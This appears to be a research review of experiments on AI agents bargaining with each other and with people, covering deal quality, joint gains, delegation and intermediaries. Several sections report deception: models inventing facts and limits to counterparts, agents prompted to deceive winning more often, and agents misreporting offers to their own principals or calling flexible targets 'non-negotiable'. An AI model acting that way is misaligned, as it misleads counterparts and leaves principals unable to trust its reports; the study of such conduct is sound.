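The added prompts led to better deals but fewer of them. Without the prompts, 240 of the 260 negotiations ended in a valid deal, compared with 222 with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 20 deals to 12, and Grok 3 from 19 to 15. If every failure counts as zero, the average across all 13 models is 79% of the maximum without the prompts and 78% with them. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 still improves from 76% to 90%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from 75% to 52% and Grok 3 from 81% to 72%.

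Counting failures as zero is a harsh test, because a negotiation also fails if the agents agree but then submit final terms that don't match or that exceed a limit, and a firm could often correct such an error. There is also no student-pair failure rate for comparison. But the prompts remove the worst results only among completed deals. A firm that used these prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash would get better contracts but far fewer of them.

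The prompts also made some agents worse at protecting their own interests. In multi-issue negotiations between different models, the share of GPT-4.1's deals that left it worse off than walking away rose from 3% to 10% with the added prompts. The extra text may have overloaded weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, calculated the value of its deals correctly 80% of the time without the prompts and 57% with them.

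### Students against GPT-5

Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate with GPT-5. About half of those who named their program were MBA students, and most of the others were studying business. In the first exercise, students sold a small property to GPT-5. Price was the only issue, so every sale produced the same joint gain of $200,000. In a balanced sample of 68 completed sales, GPT-5 took 60.3% of that gain. It took 58.1% without the added prompts and 62.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

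GPT-5 clearly did better than the students, but the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from skill, because the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Roles can matter a good deal, since sellers took 63% of the gain on average in Bergemann and colleagues' price tournament. No two students negotiated with each other over this property, so we don't know what share a human buyer would have taken.

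The second exercise was a better test of win-win bargaining. Students and GPT-5 negotiated a senior marketing job with seven issues, including salary, location, remote work and a special assignment that was possible only with one of the start dates. Both sides wanted the same thing on at least one policy. Students played recruiters in half of the balanced sample and candidates in the other half. The students had just been taught about win-win deals, and GPT-5 used the added prompts.

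In 40 completed negotiations, the students took an average of 53.8% of the joint gain, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 63%. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference in most cases, so probably neither side had a big advantage, but one side may have had a small one.

These shares don't show how good the deals were. The average joint gain was 51,070 points, of which the students received 28,388 and GPT-5 22,682. Zhu and colleagues don't give the maximum for this exercise, or results for two students or two copies of GPT-5, so we have nothing to compare that total with. The margin of error implies a standard deviation in joint gains of around 7,600 points, or 15% of the average. Since the maximum was the same for every pair, some must have fallen well short of it.

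Publishing the maximum possible score would answer much of this question. If it is close to 51,000 points, students and GPT-5 work very well together. If it is 65,000, they miss more than a fifth of the possible points, even though the students had a semester of instruction and GPT-5 had special prompts.

### Who gets more when there is more to share

A model that creates little joint gain in self-play can still take a large share from others. In cross-play, each of the 13 models bargained 144 times in each of three exercises: the marketing job, the license for a health product, and an emergency tree-removal job where only the price was negotiable. The table gives results from runs without the added prompts. "Several issues" combines the first two exercises, and false claims are per 100 messages.

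| Model | Joint gain in self-play | Share: several issues | Share: price only | False claims: several issues | False claims: price only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 56% | 63% | 20 | 29 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 52% | 53% | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 50% | 51% | 33 | 35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84% | 55% | 56% | 16 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 54% | 42% | 23 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 46% | 52% | 31 | 38 |
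| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 59% | 45% | 23 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 47% | 52% | 14 | 30 |

Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share when several issues were being negotiated, although the deals it made with copies of itself were among the worst. It was one of the weakest when only price was being negotiated, so a buyer that chose a model for a complex contract by its record in price haggling would have ranked Opus near the bottom. These shares come from completed deals and don't show whether Opus's counterparts did well or badly in absolute terms.

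In the license exercise, the joint gain comes from a disagreement between an inventor and a firm about how likely a health product is to win regulatory approval. Suppose the inventor thinks the chance is 60% and the firm thinks it is 20%. By their own estimates, a $10 million bonus payable only on approval is worth $6 million to the inventor and costs the firm $2 million. Both therefore prefer a contract with a large bonus and a smaller payment up front. Unlike the gain from trading salary for bonus, this gain depends partly on at least one side being wrong about the chance of approval.

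Models that did well in one kind of deal didn't always do well in the other. Gemini 3 Pro ranked second of the 13 models in the job negotiation and tenth in the license negotiation. The two versions of PieArena also rank different models first across both exercises. The first version puts GPT-5 at the top when models use the added prompts, while the revision, which uses a different statistical model, puts Grok 3 slightly ahead. The two models are too close for the order to matter much.

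### False claims and reputation

To measure honesty, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the transcripts and each side's private instructions. GPT-5 counted invented facts, such as a boss who had refused a request, and false statements about an agent's own limits, its alternatives or the rules. It didn't count opinions, arithmetic errors or vague remarks such as "budget is tight".

Most models made more false claims when they bargained over price alone than when they bargained over several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate doubled, and o4-mini's rose from 6 to 47 per 100 messages. When price is the only issue, an agent has little to offer in exchange for a concession, and many of its arguments concern costs or rival quotes that nobody can check. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, making 24 false claims per 100 messages on price alone and 48 when several issues were open.

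Small differences between these rates mean little, because lies are hard to count. Two people who independently counted them in 96 transcripts agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.64. Of eight models tried as judges, GPT-5 did best, with a correlation of 0.76 between its counts and the average of the two people's, while three others' counts barely tracked the human ones. The difference between Grok 4's 7 false claims and Gemini 3 Pro's 48 is much too large for judging errors to explain. But the comparison covers only models, so it can't show whether they bluff more than MBA students do.

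False claims were associated with only a small advantage. In 3,270 multi-issue deals between models, an agent that made about 58 more false claims per 100 messages than its counterpart took 1.9 percentage points more of the joint gain. This correlation accounts for which models were playing, but it doesn't prove that the false claims caused the larger share.

GPT-5.2 separately rated each agent's reputation, meaning how suitable it seemed for repeat business, on its integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Agents with better reputations took smaller shares. The first version of the paper reports that an agent's share fell 22.8 points for each unit of reputation and rose 3.2 points for each unit of lying. The first figure looks so large because one unit of reputation is the entire scale, from worst to best. For a typical gap of 8 points on a 100-point scale, the fall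 was only 1.8 percentage points. Part of that fall may come from how reputation was rated, since agents scored higher for acknowledging the other side's costs and offering trade-offs, and such agents may also concede more.

The reputation scores also didn't reflect many of the lies. The model that rated reputation was given only the conversation, not the private instructions that would have exposed false claims. GPT-5.2 itself had the highest reputation score of the 13 models, at 64 out of 100, despite making 34 false claims per 100 messages across the three exercises. Gemini 3 Pro ranked third despite making 40 per 100. The scores therefore measure how trustworthy an agent appears while its counterpart can't check what it says, and a supplier that later discovered the truth might trust the agent less.

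### Similar totals from different trades

An agent can also match people's results while bargaining in a way that a tougher counterpart could exploit. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people recruited online with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. Groups of three traded colored chips that each player valued differently. People played with other people, and each model played with copies of itself, from the same starting positions.

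Each player began with ten chips of every color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, so it served as money. Each player privately valued every other color at between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. If one player valued blue at $0.20 and another at $0.90, selling a blue chip for a green one gained the seller $0.30 and the buyer $0.40. Each player could propose three trades, without discussion, and the other two accepted or refused. To give the human players an incentive to trade well, they kept their gains from one of their two games as a bonus.

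The third kind of player was a program that Qian and colleagues wrote for this game. It started with every possible set of values for the other players, proposed the trade with the highest expected profit, and used each acceptance or refusal to rule out values. The table gives each group's gains as a percentage of the most that players with full information could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off.

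| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, asked to compare three proposals | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Specialized program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

GPT-4o's results with simple instructions didn't differ significantly from people's in any version of the game, but it traded differently. In the three-color game, people whose proposals succeeded gave about as many chips as they received and gained $1.21 on average. GPT-4o gave 1.77 chips for each one it received and gained $0.44. It also proposed some trades that would have lost it money, despite instructions not to.

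GPT-4o's generous offers didn't reduce the group's total because another copy of GPT-4o received whatever it gave away. In a mixed group, the same offers would have benefited other traders instead. Qian and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, but they warn that tougher counterparts could exploit such offers. Equal totals therefore don't show that GPT-4o can safely replace a human trader.

GPT-4o also tended to commit its chips too early. In one example from the study, a player gave up nine of ten red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. The next proposal would have exchanged all ten for a gain of $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. People made mistakes too, often by refusing trades that would have benefited them.

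The specialized program's higher score shows that people missed a lot of possible gains, but it isn't a realistic target for them. The program knew exactly how the values were distributed, and it assumed that other players would accept any profitable trade, which was true of the copies of itself it played with. Its successful proposals earned it $3.17 on average, almost three times what people's proposals earned them. People often turn down lopsided offers, so the program might have done worse if it had played with them.

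Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, both smaller models from 2025, achieved smaller gains than people and GPT-4o. About 90% of their proposals offered to trade one chip for another. A group could make only nine proposals per game and had 90 chips in the three-color version, so trading one chip at a time missed most of the possible gain, even when every trade was sensible.

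### Avoiding conflict without talking

Two sides can also lose joint gain by claiming the same thing. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players, without communicating, each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If both assign a 10-point disk to the same player, that player gets 10 points, but if they disagree, each loses 2.

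The disks are worth the same to both players, so there are no trades to discover. The players need a common idea of who should get what, and the layout suggests giving each disk to the nearest player. Aharon and colleagues paired two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with choices that 93 students had made in an earlier experiment. The students didn't know a model would be their partner, and might have chosen differently if they had.

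The larger model behaved most like a player who follows the nearest-player rule, and it rarely claimed a disk that the student also claimed. It averaged 28.5 points, and its student partners averaged 32.0. The smaller model also averaged 28.5 points, but its partners averaged only 18.8. Pairs with the larger model therefore scored 13 points more in total, even though the two models' own scores were the same. Setting the models to reason longer didn't reliably raise either side's score.

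Aharon and colleagues also told the models to play greedily. The larger model's score fell to 27.3 and the smaller one's to 25.3, because claiming more disks led to more conflicts. When they told the models to cooperate instead, the larger model's score rose slightly to 29.1 and its partners' to 32.9.

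## What changes when people bargain with or through AI agents?

People who know they are bargaining with a machine, unlike the students in the Bargaining Table experiment, may feel less obliged to be fair to it or expect it to behave differently from a person. People who send an AI agent to bargain for them can overrule it or instruct it badly. Tests with only models do not measure either effect, so their results may not hold once people take part.

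### Do people offer a machine less?

People bargain differently with AI, but only slightly in the closest comparison so far. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points in a game with up to three stages. The first player makes an offer, which the second player can accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer, and if the second player refuses that, both get nothing. Points lose value at each stage. In the second stage, each point is worth 0.6 to the first player and 0.4 to the second, and in the third stage 0.36 and 0.16.

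Backward induction gives the theoretical solution. In the third stage, the first player could offer nothing and keep 100 points, worth 36. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 points in the second stage, which are also worth 36 to the first player. That would leave the second player with 40 points, worth 16, so an opening offer of about 16 should be enough.

Each student played ten rounds under one of three conditions. Some faced another student, and some faced GPT-5.4, with nobody paid for its points. The rest also faced GPT-5.4, but its points could determine another student's payment. The last row of the table is calculated from the published payoffs and the stage at which each game ended.

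| | Against a person | Against AI | Against AI whose points could pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Joint gain, out of 100 | 89 | 90–92 | 94–96 |

People offered the AI agent 3.5 points less than they offered another person, but their offers were still far above the theoretical 16. The lower offers changed how the two sides split the points but didn't reduce the joint gain, because the agent accepted most of them.

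After a refused opening offer, 11 of 15 pairs of people ended with nothing, compared with 5 of 38 pairs of a person and an AI agent. One likely reason is that GPT-5.4 made conciliatory counteroffers, averaging 58 points when nobody was paid for its points, while people who refused another person's offer countered with 27 on average, worth only 16 to the first player. But delay had already destroyed much of the value that late agreements could save, so the joint gain was about the same in both conditions.

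Students accepted more low offers when the AI agent's points could pay somebody, even though refusing now lost them less money on average because their own points counted only half the time. Concern for the other person is therefore a plausible explanation, but not a certain one. Of the 26 students in this condition, 15 reported that the rule had little influence on them, and the difference comes from 18 refusals in one group and 3 in the other. The rule didn't make people's own offers more generous. A firm might get fewer refusals by making clear that its agent bargains for real people, but this experiment gives no reason to expect better offers.

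Before playing, students who would face an AI agent predicted about the same opening offers as those who would face a person, so their predictions don't explain why they offered the AI agent less. Afterward, those who had faced an AI agent reported less anger and disappointment, and fewer of them reported having punished unfair offers.

Other experiments have found stronger reactions. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected unfavorable offers from AI more often than similar offers from people. They also cite a 2022 study by Erlei and colleagues in which many people gave up money to avoid bargaining with an AI system. Such reactions lower joint gain when they prevent a deal.

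### What people expect a model to do

People can also play differently because they expect a model to reason better than a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students in Edinburgh choose numbers from 0 to 100 in groups of three. Whoever came closest to the target, two thirds of the group's average, won £3. The average can't be higher than 100, so the target can't be higher than 67. If everybody sees this, nobody chooses more than 67, and the target can't be higher than 44. Repeating this reasoning leads everybody to choose zero.

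The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 when they knew they were playing ChatGPT and Claude. The number who chose zero rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize, although the total prize was the same whatever anyone chose.

Both expectations were wrong. The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, each chose 50, so any lower number would have beaten them. The mistake did not hurt the students in this game, but it could hurt players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects a model to follow game theory would expect it to defect and might defect first. A model that copies its partner's last move, as Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did in Affonso's tests, would then retaliate, leaving both worse off. Someone who expects a model to be cooperative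 might cooperate with it or try to exploit it.

The effect on the average may be smaller than it looks, because every student played against people first and could have learned from that. In the three sessions where students had already tried several versions of the game, the difference in averages was 4 points instead of 6 and could have been due to chance. The experiment took place in April 2024, and people who have since used better models may expect different things of them.

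### Promises that nobody enforces

People gave AI opponents very little help in a longer game where players could make and break alliances. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a conquest game similar to the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Players can negotiate in private, though they don't have to keep their promises, and can help an opponent by placing troops on that opponent's territory.

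Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI agents drawn from six models. The researchers then had AI agents play from the same starting positions.

| | People | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Different opponents approached | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
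| Deals made without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People received more than five promises of support for each one they gave, while the models gave more than they received. People also approached more opponents than the average model did, were more willing to attack an opponent they had negotiated with, and left more negotiations without a deal.

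These one-sided deals can't fully explain why people won so often. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did while promising almost twice as much support as others promised it. It resembled people mainly in approaching several opponents and attacking some of those it negotiated with. Still, asking for more support seems to help. When O'Neill and colleagues prompted agents to ask for more, their win rate against unprompted agents rose from 22.2% to 30.9%.

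The evidence that people are less reliable partners than AI agents is clear only in the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between people and the average model could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract calls people "significantly less reliable partners." The study also can't show whether people or models lie more, because the researchers detected deception by comparing a model's messages with the private reasons it gave for them, and people didn't record their reasons. Deception did help among the models, where agents prompted to deceive when necessary won 32.7% of their games.

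None of the games had four human players, so we don't know whether people gave so little because their opponents were machines or because they always play this way. The exercises in which Zhu and colleagues had MBA students negotiate with GPT-5 have the same problem. Since only one player can win the conquest game, helping an opponent also has a downside that it might not have between long-term business partners.

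### Adviser, coach or delegate

AI can also help a person negotiate without taking over completely. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) describes a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can bargain as an agent, coach a negotiator, support a team, or mediate between the parties. The AI has a different amount of authority in each role, which affects how much chance people have to correct its mistakes or reject its good ideas.

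*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of control in the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used to compare people with GPT-4o. An adviser suggested each move, which the player could accept or edit. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't change it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompts that, in simulations, had made it trade better than people. The 243 participants played in groups of three. Each person played one game with each kind of help and chose on every turn whether to use it.

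| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who preferred it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in joint gain, in percentage points of the maximum | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Proposals for which players used AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Accepted trades proposed with AI | 158 | 157 | 160 |
| Average joint gain from those trades | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Accepted trades proposed without AI | 157 | 200 | 186 |
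| Average joint gain from those trades | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI help. Groups did about as well with the adviser, the most popular option, as they would have without AI, while the delegate seemed to help them. The delegate's advantage is uncertain, though. It could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for testing three kinds of help, and the comparison group without AI came from an earlier experiment instead of a random draw from the same players.

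Players who preferred the adviser often wanted to stay in control. That was reasonable, since nobody had told them the AI traded better than people. Players who trusted AI more before the game also used it more.

### Did people spoil good proposals?

Zhu, Thain and colleagues argue that people lost much of the AI's value by editing or ignoring its suggestions. Players changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the adviser. About half of these changes made the trade smaller, and 37% made it larger. Only 31% of players who consulted the coach changed their offer afterward, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original choice 96% of the time.

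Qian and colleagues attribute people's concessions in this game to norms of fairness. Small, even swaps look fair, which could earn goodwill in a lasting relationship. But the game ended after nine turns, so players had little reason to care about goodwill.

Editing doesn't seem to have been the main problem. There were almost as many AI-assisted trades with the adviser, where people could edit them, as with the delegate, where they couldn't, and they were worth nearly as much. Almost 90% of the difference in total gain between the adviser and delegate games came from trades that people proposed without AI, which were more common and more valuable in the delegate games. These figures cover only accepted trades, so they would miss any loss from edited proposals that other players refused.

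One explanation is that a delegate's offers improved the market for everyone. A large, sensible trade can leave players with chips that make later trades possible, and it can show cautious players that others will accept a large trade. Players who never used the delegate for a proposal each earned 21.8% of the maximum group gain, compared with 17.9% for players in the earlier games without AI. Players who did use it earned slightly less, 20.1%, so the delegates don't seem to have helped their users by hurting other players.

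However, the players who chose not to delegate may have been better traders. The adviser games had about as many good AI-assisted trades as the delegate games, yet players who didn't use the adviser earned no more than players without AI. Zhu, Thain and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and the benefit to non-users could also be due to chance. Time pressure may also have affected the results. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took about 11 seconds to respond, which left less time to study an adviser's suggestion or redraft after a coach's comments, neither of which was needed with a delegate.

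A fairer test would give everyone enough time and assign some players to delegate every move, so that skilled traders couldn't opt out. The clearest result so far is that people didn't choose the help that seemed to serve them best. Their control over the AI may have lowered the joint gain, but the experiment doesn't show how.

### A principal who stays in touch

Principals who stay closely involved can also earn more themselves. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 negotiations with eight models. Some agents received their principal's preferences in writing and then bargained alone. Others could consult the principal throughout and needed the principal's consent to the final deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the principals, so the results may not hold for real people, who could be less consistent or less patient.

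Agents with an involved principal earned 13.7% more on average. A conversation at the start alone produced about half of this improvement. A principal who answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you" produced no improvement.

An involved principal raised agents' earnings most when the two sides had a fixed gain to divide, by 36% when they haggled over the price of one item and by 26% when they split $100. Unless more negotiations ended in agreement, the extra money came from the other side. An involved principal made no clear difference in the two games where players divided several kinds of items that they valued differently. So consulting the principal helped agents claim a larger share, but there is no sign that it helped them find win-win deals. Pan and colleagues report only the earnings of the side with the principal, so the effect on the joint gain is unknown.

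Involved principals also made agents more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed demand (in 17% of negotiations instead of 3%). In one case, the principal called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". This can hide a win-win deal. If a supplier would gladly wait for payment in return for a larger order, but its agent insists on early payment, the buyer may never suggest that exchange.

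Some agents also misled their own principals, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. This happened in 14% of negotiations, ranging from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. False or improper statements to the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Most of these were inaccurate accounts of the negotiation so far, which may have been mistakes rather than lies, and they didn't improve the agents' results. A principal who relies on an agent's account of the talks can still approve a bad deal or refuse a good one.

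### The person who writes the instructions

Most people who bargain through an AI agent will control it by writing instructions before the bargaining starts. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra created an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. They compared the results with those of people who bargained directly in the same market.

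Outcomes varied at least as much between AI agents as between people, and probably more, even though the same model bargained for everyone. Imas and colleagues then matched agents with different counterparts, which helps separate the effect of an agent's instructions from the luck of whom it met. Results differed with the identity and characteristics of the people who had written the instructions. These differences between people often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared.

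People also differed in what the researchers call "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what its user wants. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), personal characteristics predicted this ability, so delegation could create a new source of inequality. Two firms that use the same model may therefore get very different deals. A benchmark in which researchers write one careful prompt for every agent doesn't show how a model will perform with an ordinary buyer's instructions.

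More varied prices don't by themselves lower the joint gain. Poor instructions lower it when they make an agent refuse a deal its principal would have accepted, or when they omit something the principal would have traded. A buyer who writes only "get the lowest price" gives the agent no reason to ask about delivery dates, even if faster delivery would be worth more to the buyer than any discount.

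## What helps people and AI agents reach better joint deals?

Warmer agents reach more deals, and a neutral intermediary can get people to revise deals they have already made. Telling both sides more about each other sometimes helps them and sometimes prevents trades that would have benefited both. A veto protects each member of a group from a harmful deal, but it can leave the group with no deal. Researchers tested these four changes in different exercises, so the effect sizes below can't be ranked.

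| Change | Who bargained | Main effect | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much warmer instructions | Copies of GPT-4o mini | About 11 more deals per 100 | The warm agent's principal, who gets slightly less from each completed deal |
| A private AI intermediary after the first deal | Pairs of people | 87% of pairs adopted its revised deal | Nobody clearly, but the study didn't score joint gain |
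| Exact values instead of rankings | Ten models | In auctions, less joint gain for nine models, by up to 35 percentage points | Both sides, when trades fail |
| Unanimous instead of majority votes | Copies of GPT-4.1 | Harmful deals fell from 15 in 24 votes to none | Everyone, because only 2 of 24 offers passed |

### Warmth, dominance and instructions to cooperate

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with all the others over the price of a chair, a job offer and a rental contract. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions differed.

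GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness). An agent could score high on both. Agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth reached about 11 more deals per 100, while dominance had no clear effect on the number of deals. The table, converted from the published estimates, shows how a 50-point difference affected what an agent earned for its own side.

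| | Chair (price only) | Job offer | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, all negotiations | +11% | +7% | +12% |
| Warmth, completed deals only | no clear effect | −2% | −3% |
| Dominance, all negotiations | +11% | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Dominance, completed deals only | +10% | +1% | no clear effect |

Warmth helped because failing to reach a deal left agents much worse off. An agent that failed to sell or buy the chair earned nothing, and one that failed to agree on a job or a rental got 500 points, compared with more than 2,000 for a typical deal. An agent with a good outside option would have less to gain from reaching a deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may also matter less when the other side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness.

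Warm agents created more joint gain only because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warmth made almost no difference to the joint gain. In the job exercise, a difference would have been hard to detect because the joint gain in completed deals varied by only about 2%. Over all negotiations, 50 points of warmth raised the counterpart's satisfaction by roughly a quarter to half a point, from averages between 4.4 and 5.0. Among completed deals, the increase was less than 0.02 points, so the other side mostly appreciated getting a deal.

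According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one entry, an agent told to win by ruthless tactics, drove away so many counterparts that it struggled to earn much. Another was told to behave like a therapist, but also to use what it learned to get as much as possible for itself. It did well on deals, joint gain, its own earnings and the impression it left.

These results are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. GPT-4o mini was by far the weakest bargainer in the price test by Zhang and colleagues, and stronger models may respond differently to a friendly counterpart. Entrants moved in the wrong direction after seeing their results in a practice round, making their agents colder and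 more dominant on average.

Some successful methods were specific to AI. The agent that earned the most in the job and rental negotiations first reasoned privately about its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, much as agents must do under PieArena's planning prompts. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain and second for the counterpart's satisfaction. Another agent, which tricked its counterparts into revealing private information, was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the counterpart's satisfaction.

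A direct instruction to cooperate may have a larger effect than tone. In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) found that without such an instruction, models' success rates in role-played negotiations were 50–80% lower than with it and 50–60% lower than people's in earlier studies. Giving the agents agreeable personalities had little effect. This seems to conflict with the competition's results, but many entrants wrote detailed advice, while a personality trait gives an agent little guidance. A higher success rate doesn't show whether the principals got good terms.

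### An intermediary who hears both sides

In the web-domain sale described earlier, the buyer hides an urgent deadline because the seller could use it to raise the price. Yang and Nyarko let people keep such secrets until they had settled the price, an approach that Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation research, proposed in 1985. Once two parties have a deal, a neutral third party talks to each separately and suggests a better one, which replaces the first only if both accept.

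Sharing information is safer once the original terms are settled, because the other side can no longer use it to change them. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could have driven down the price, but 94% of winning suppliers did when asked afterward.

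In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 people online to play buyers and sellers of the domain. GPT-4.1 served as the intermediary for pairs in one randomly assigned group. It read each pair's agreement and chat, then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It couldn't see anyone's confidential instructions, but people could tell it anything, and could even paste the instructions in. A second GPT-4.1 agent then read both interviews and drafted a new agreement.

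The interviews most often covered public recognition or promotion (109 of 152 interviews), help with transferring the domain (95), the payment structure (83) and the closing date (81). But only 29 of the 105 people who gave a view on public recognition wanted it, while 53 of 80 wanted terms about timing. The AI may have raised some of these terms itself, since it could suggest terms after asking for background.

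The new agreements kept the price the same for 73 of 75 pairs and lowered it for two. Only 20 of the 158 deals that people had made themselves included anything besides a price, but 70 of the new agreements set payment terms and a closing date, and 65 settled who would handle the transfer and its fees. Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 pairs, only one side accepted it in nine, and neither did in one.

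People in this group also rated their final agreements more highly than people who had no intermediary. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Without intermediary | With intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
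| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

Yang and Nyarko didn't score the agreements, so how much joint gain the intermediary added is unknown. They infer from the acceptances that the AI routinely found deals that made at least one side better off and neither worse off. That is plausible, but people had other reasons to accept. They had read in the instructions that the AI looked for win-win improvements and that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, not only the price, so any extra clause may have looked valuable. The other group had no comparable interview, so some of the higher satisfaction may come from the attention people received in the interview. If each term had a known value to each side, as in PieArena, researchers could measure how much the new terms were worth.

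Earlier software had less success. In a 2016 study of the Inspire system, only 21 of 163 pairs with an improvable deal improved it. That rate isn't directly comparable with 65 of 75, because the Inspire study measured whether the new deal was better, while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances. Inspire also required people to reopen the negotiation and relied on preferences they had stated before they first negotiated, whereas GPT-4.1 asked for preferences afterward and did the drafting itself.

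Because both sides can refuse, neither has to accept less than the original deal. But someone who reveals a lot could still get little of the added gain. For example, a higher price could cancel most of what the new terms are worth to a buyer. GPT-4.1 never raised the price in this experiment, so the problem didn't arise, but an intermediary working for one side could exploit it.

### How exact information destroys trades

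Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that traders who keep their values private sometimes miss worthwhile deals. But in *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues found that revealing those values often hurts when AI agents bargain for themselves. They tested ten models in auctions, trades of several goods and haggling over a single price, and instructed every agent to maximize its own gain.

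In each auction, three copies of a model were buyers and three were sellers of identical items. Each buyer submitted a bid and each seller submitted an asking price, all at the same time and with no chance to revise. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest. Pairs traded at the midpoint of their two prices until a bid fell below the ask it was matched with. In one condition, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also knew the exact values and costs. The table gives the joint gain as a percentage of the maximum.

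| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 40. If neither knows the other's figure, each raises the risk of losing the sale with every extra dollar demanded. The buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask 50, so they trade at 60 and each gains 20. If each learns the other's figure, the buyer bids 45, knowing the seller would profit from any price above 40, and the seller asks 75, knowing the buyer could pay up to 80. The bid is now below the ask, so they don't trade and lose the joint gain of 40.

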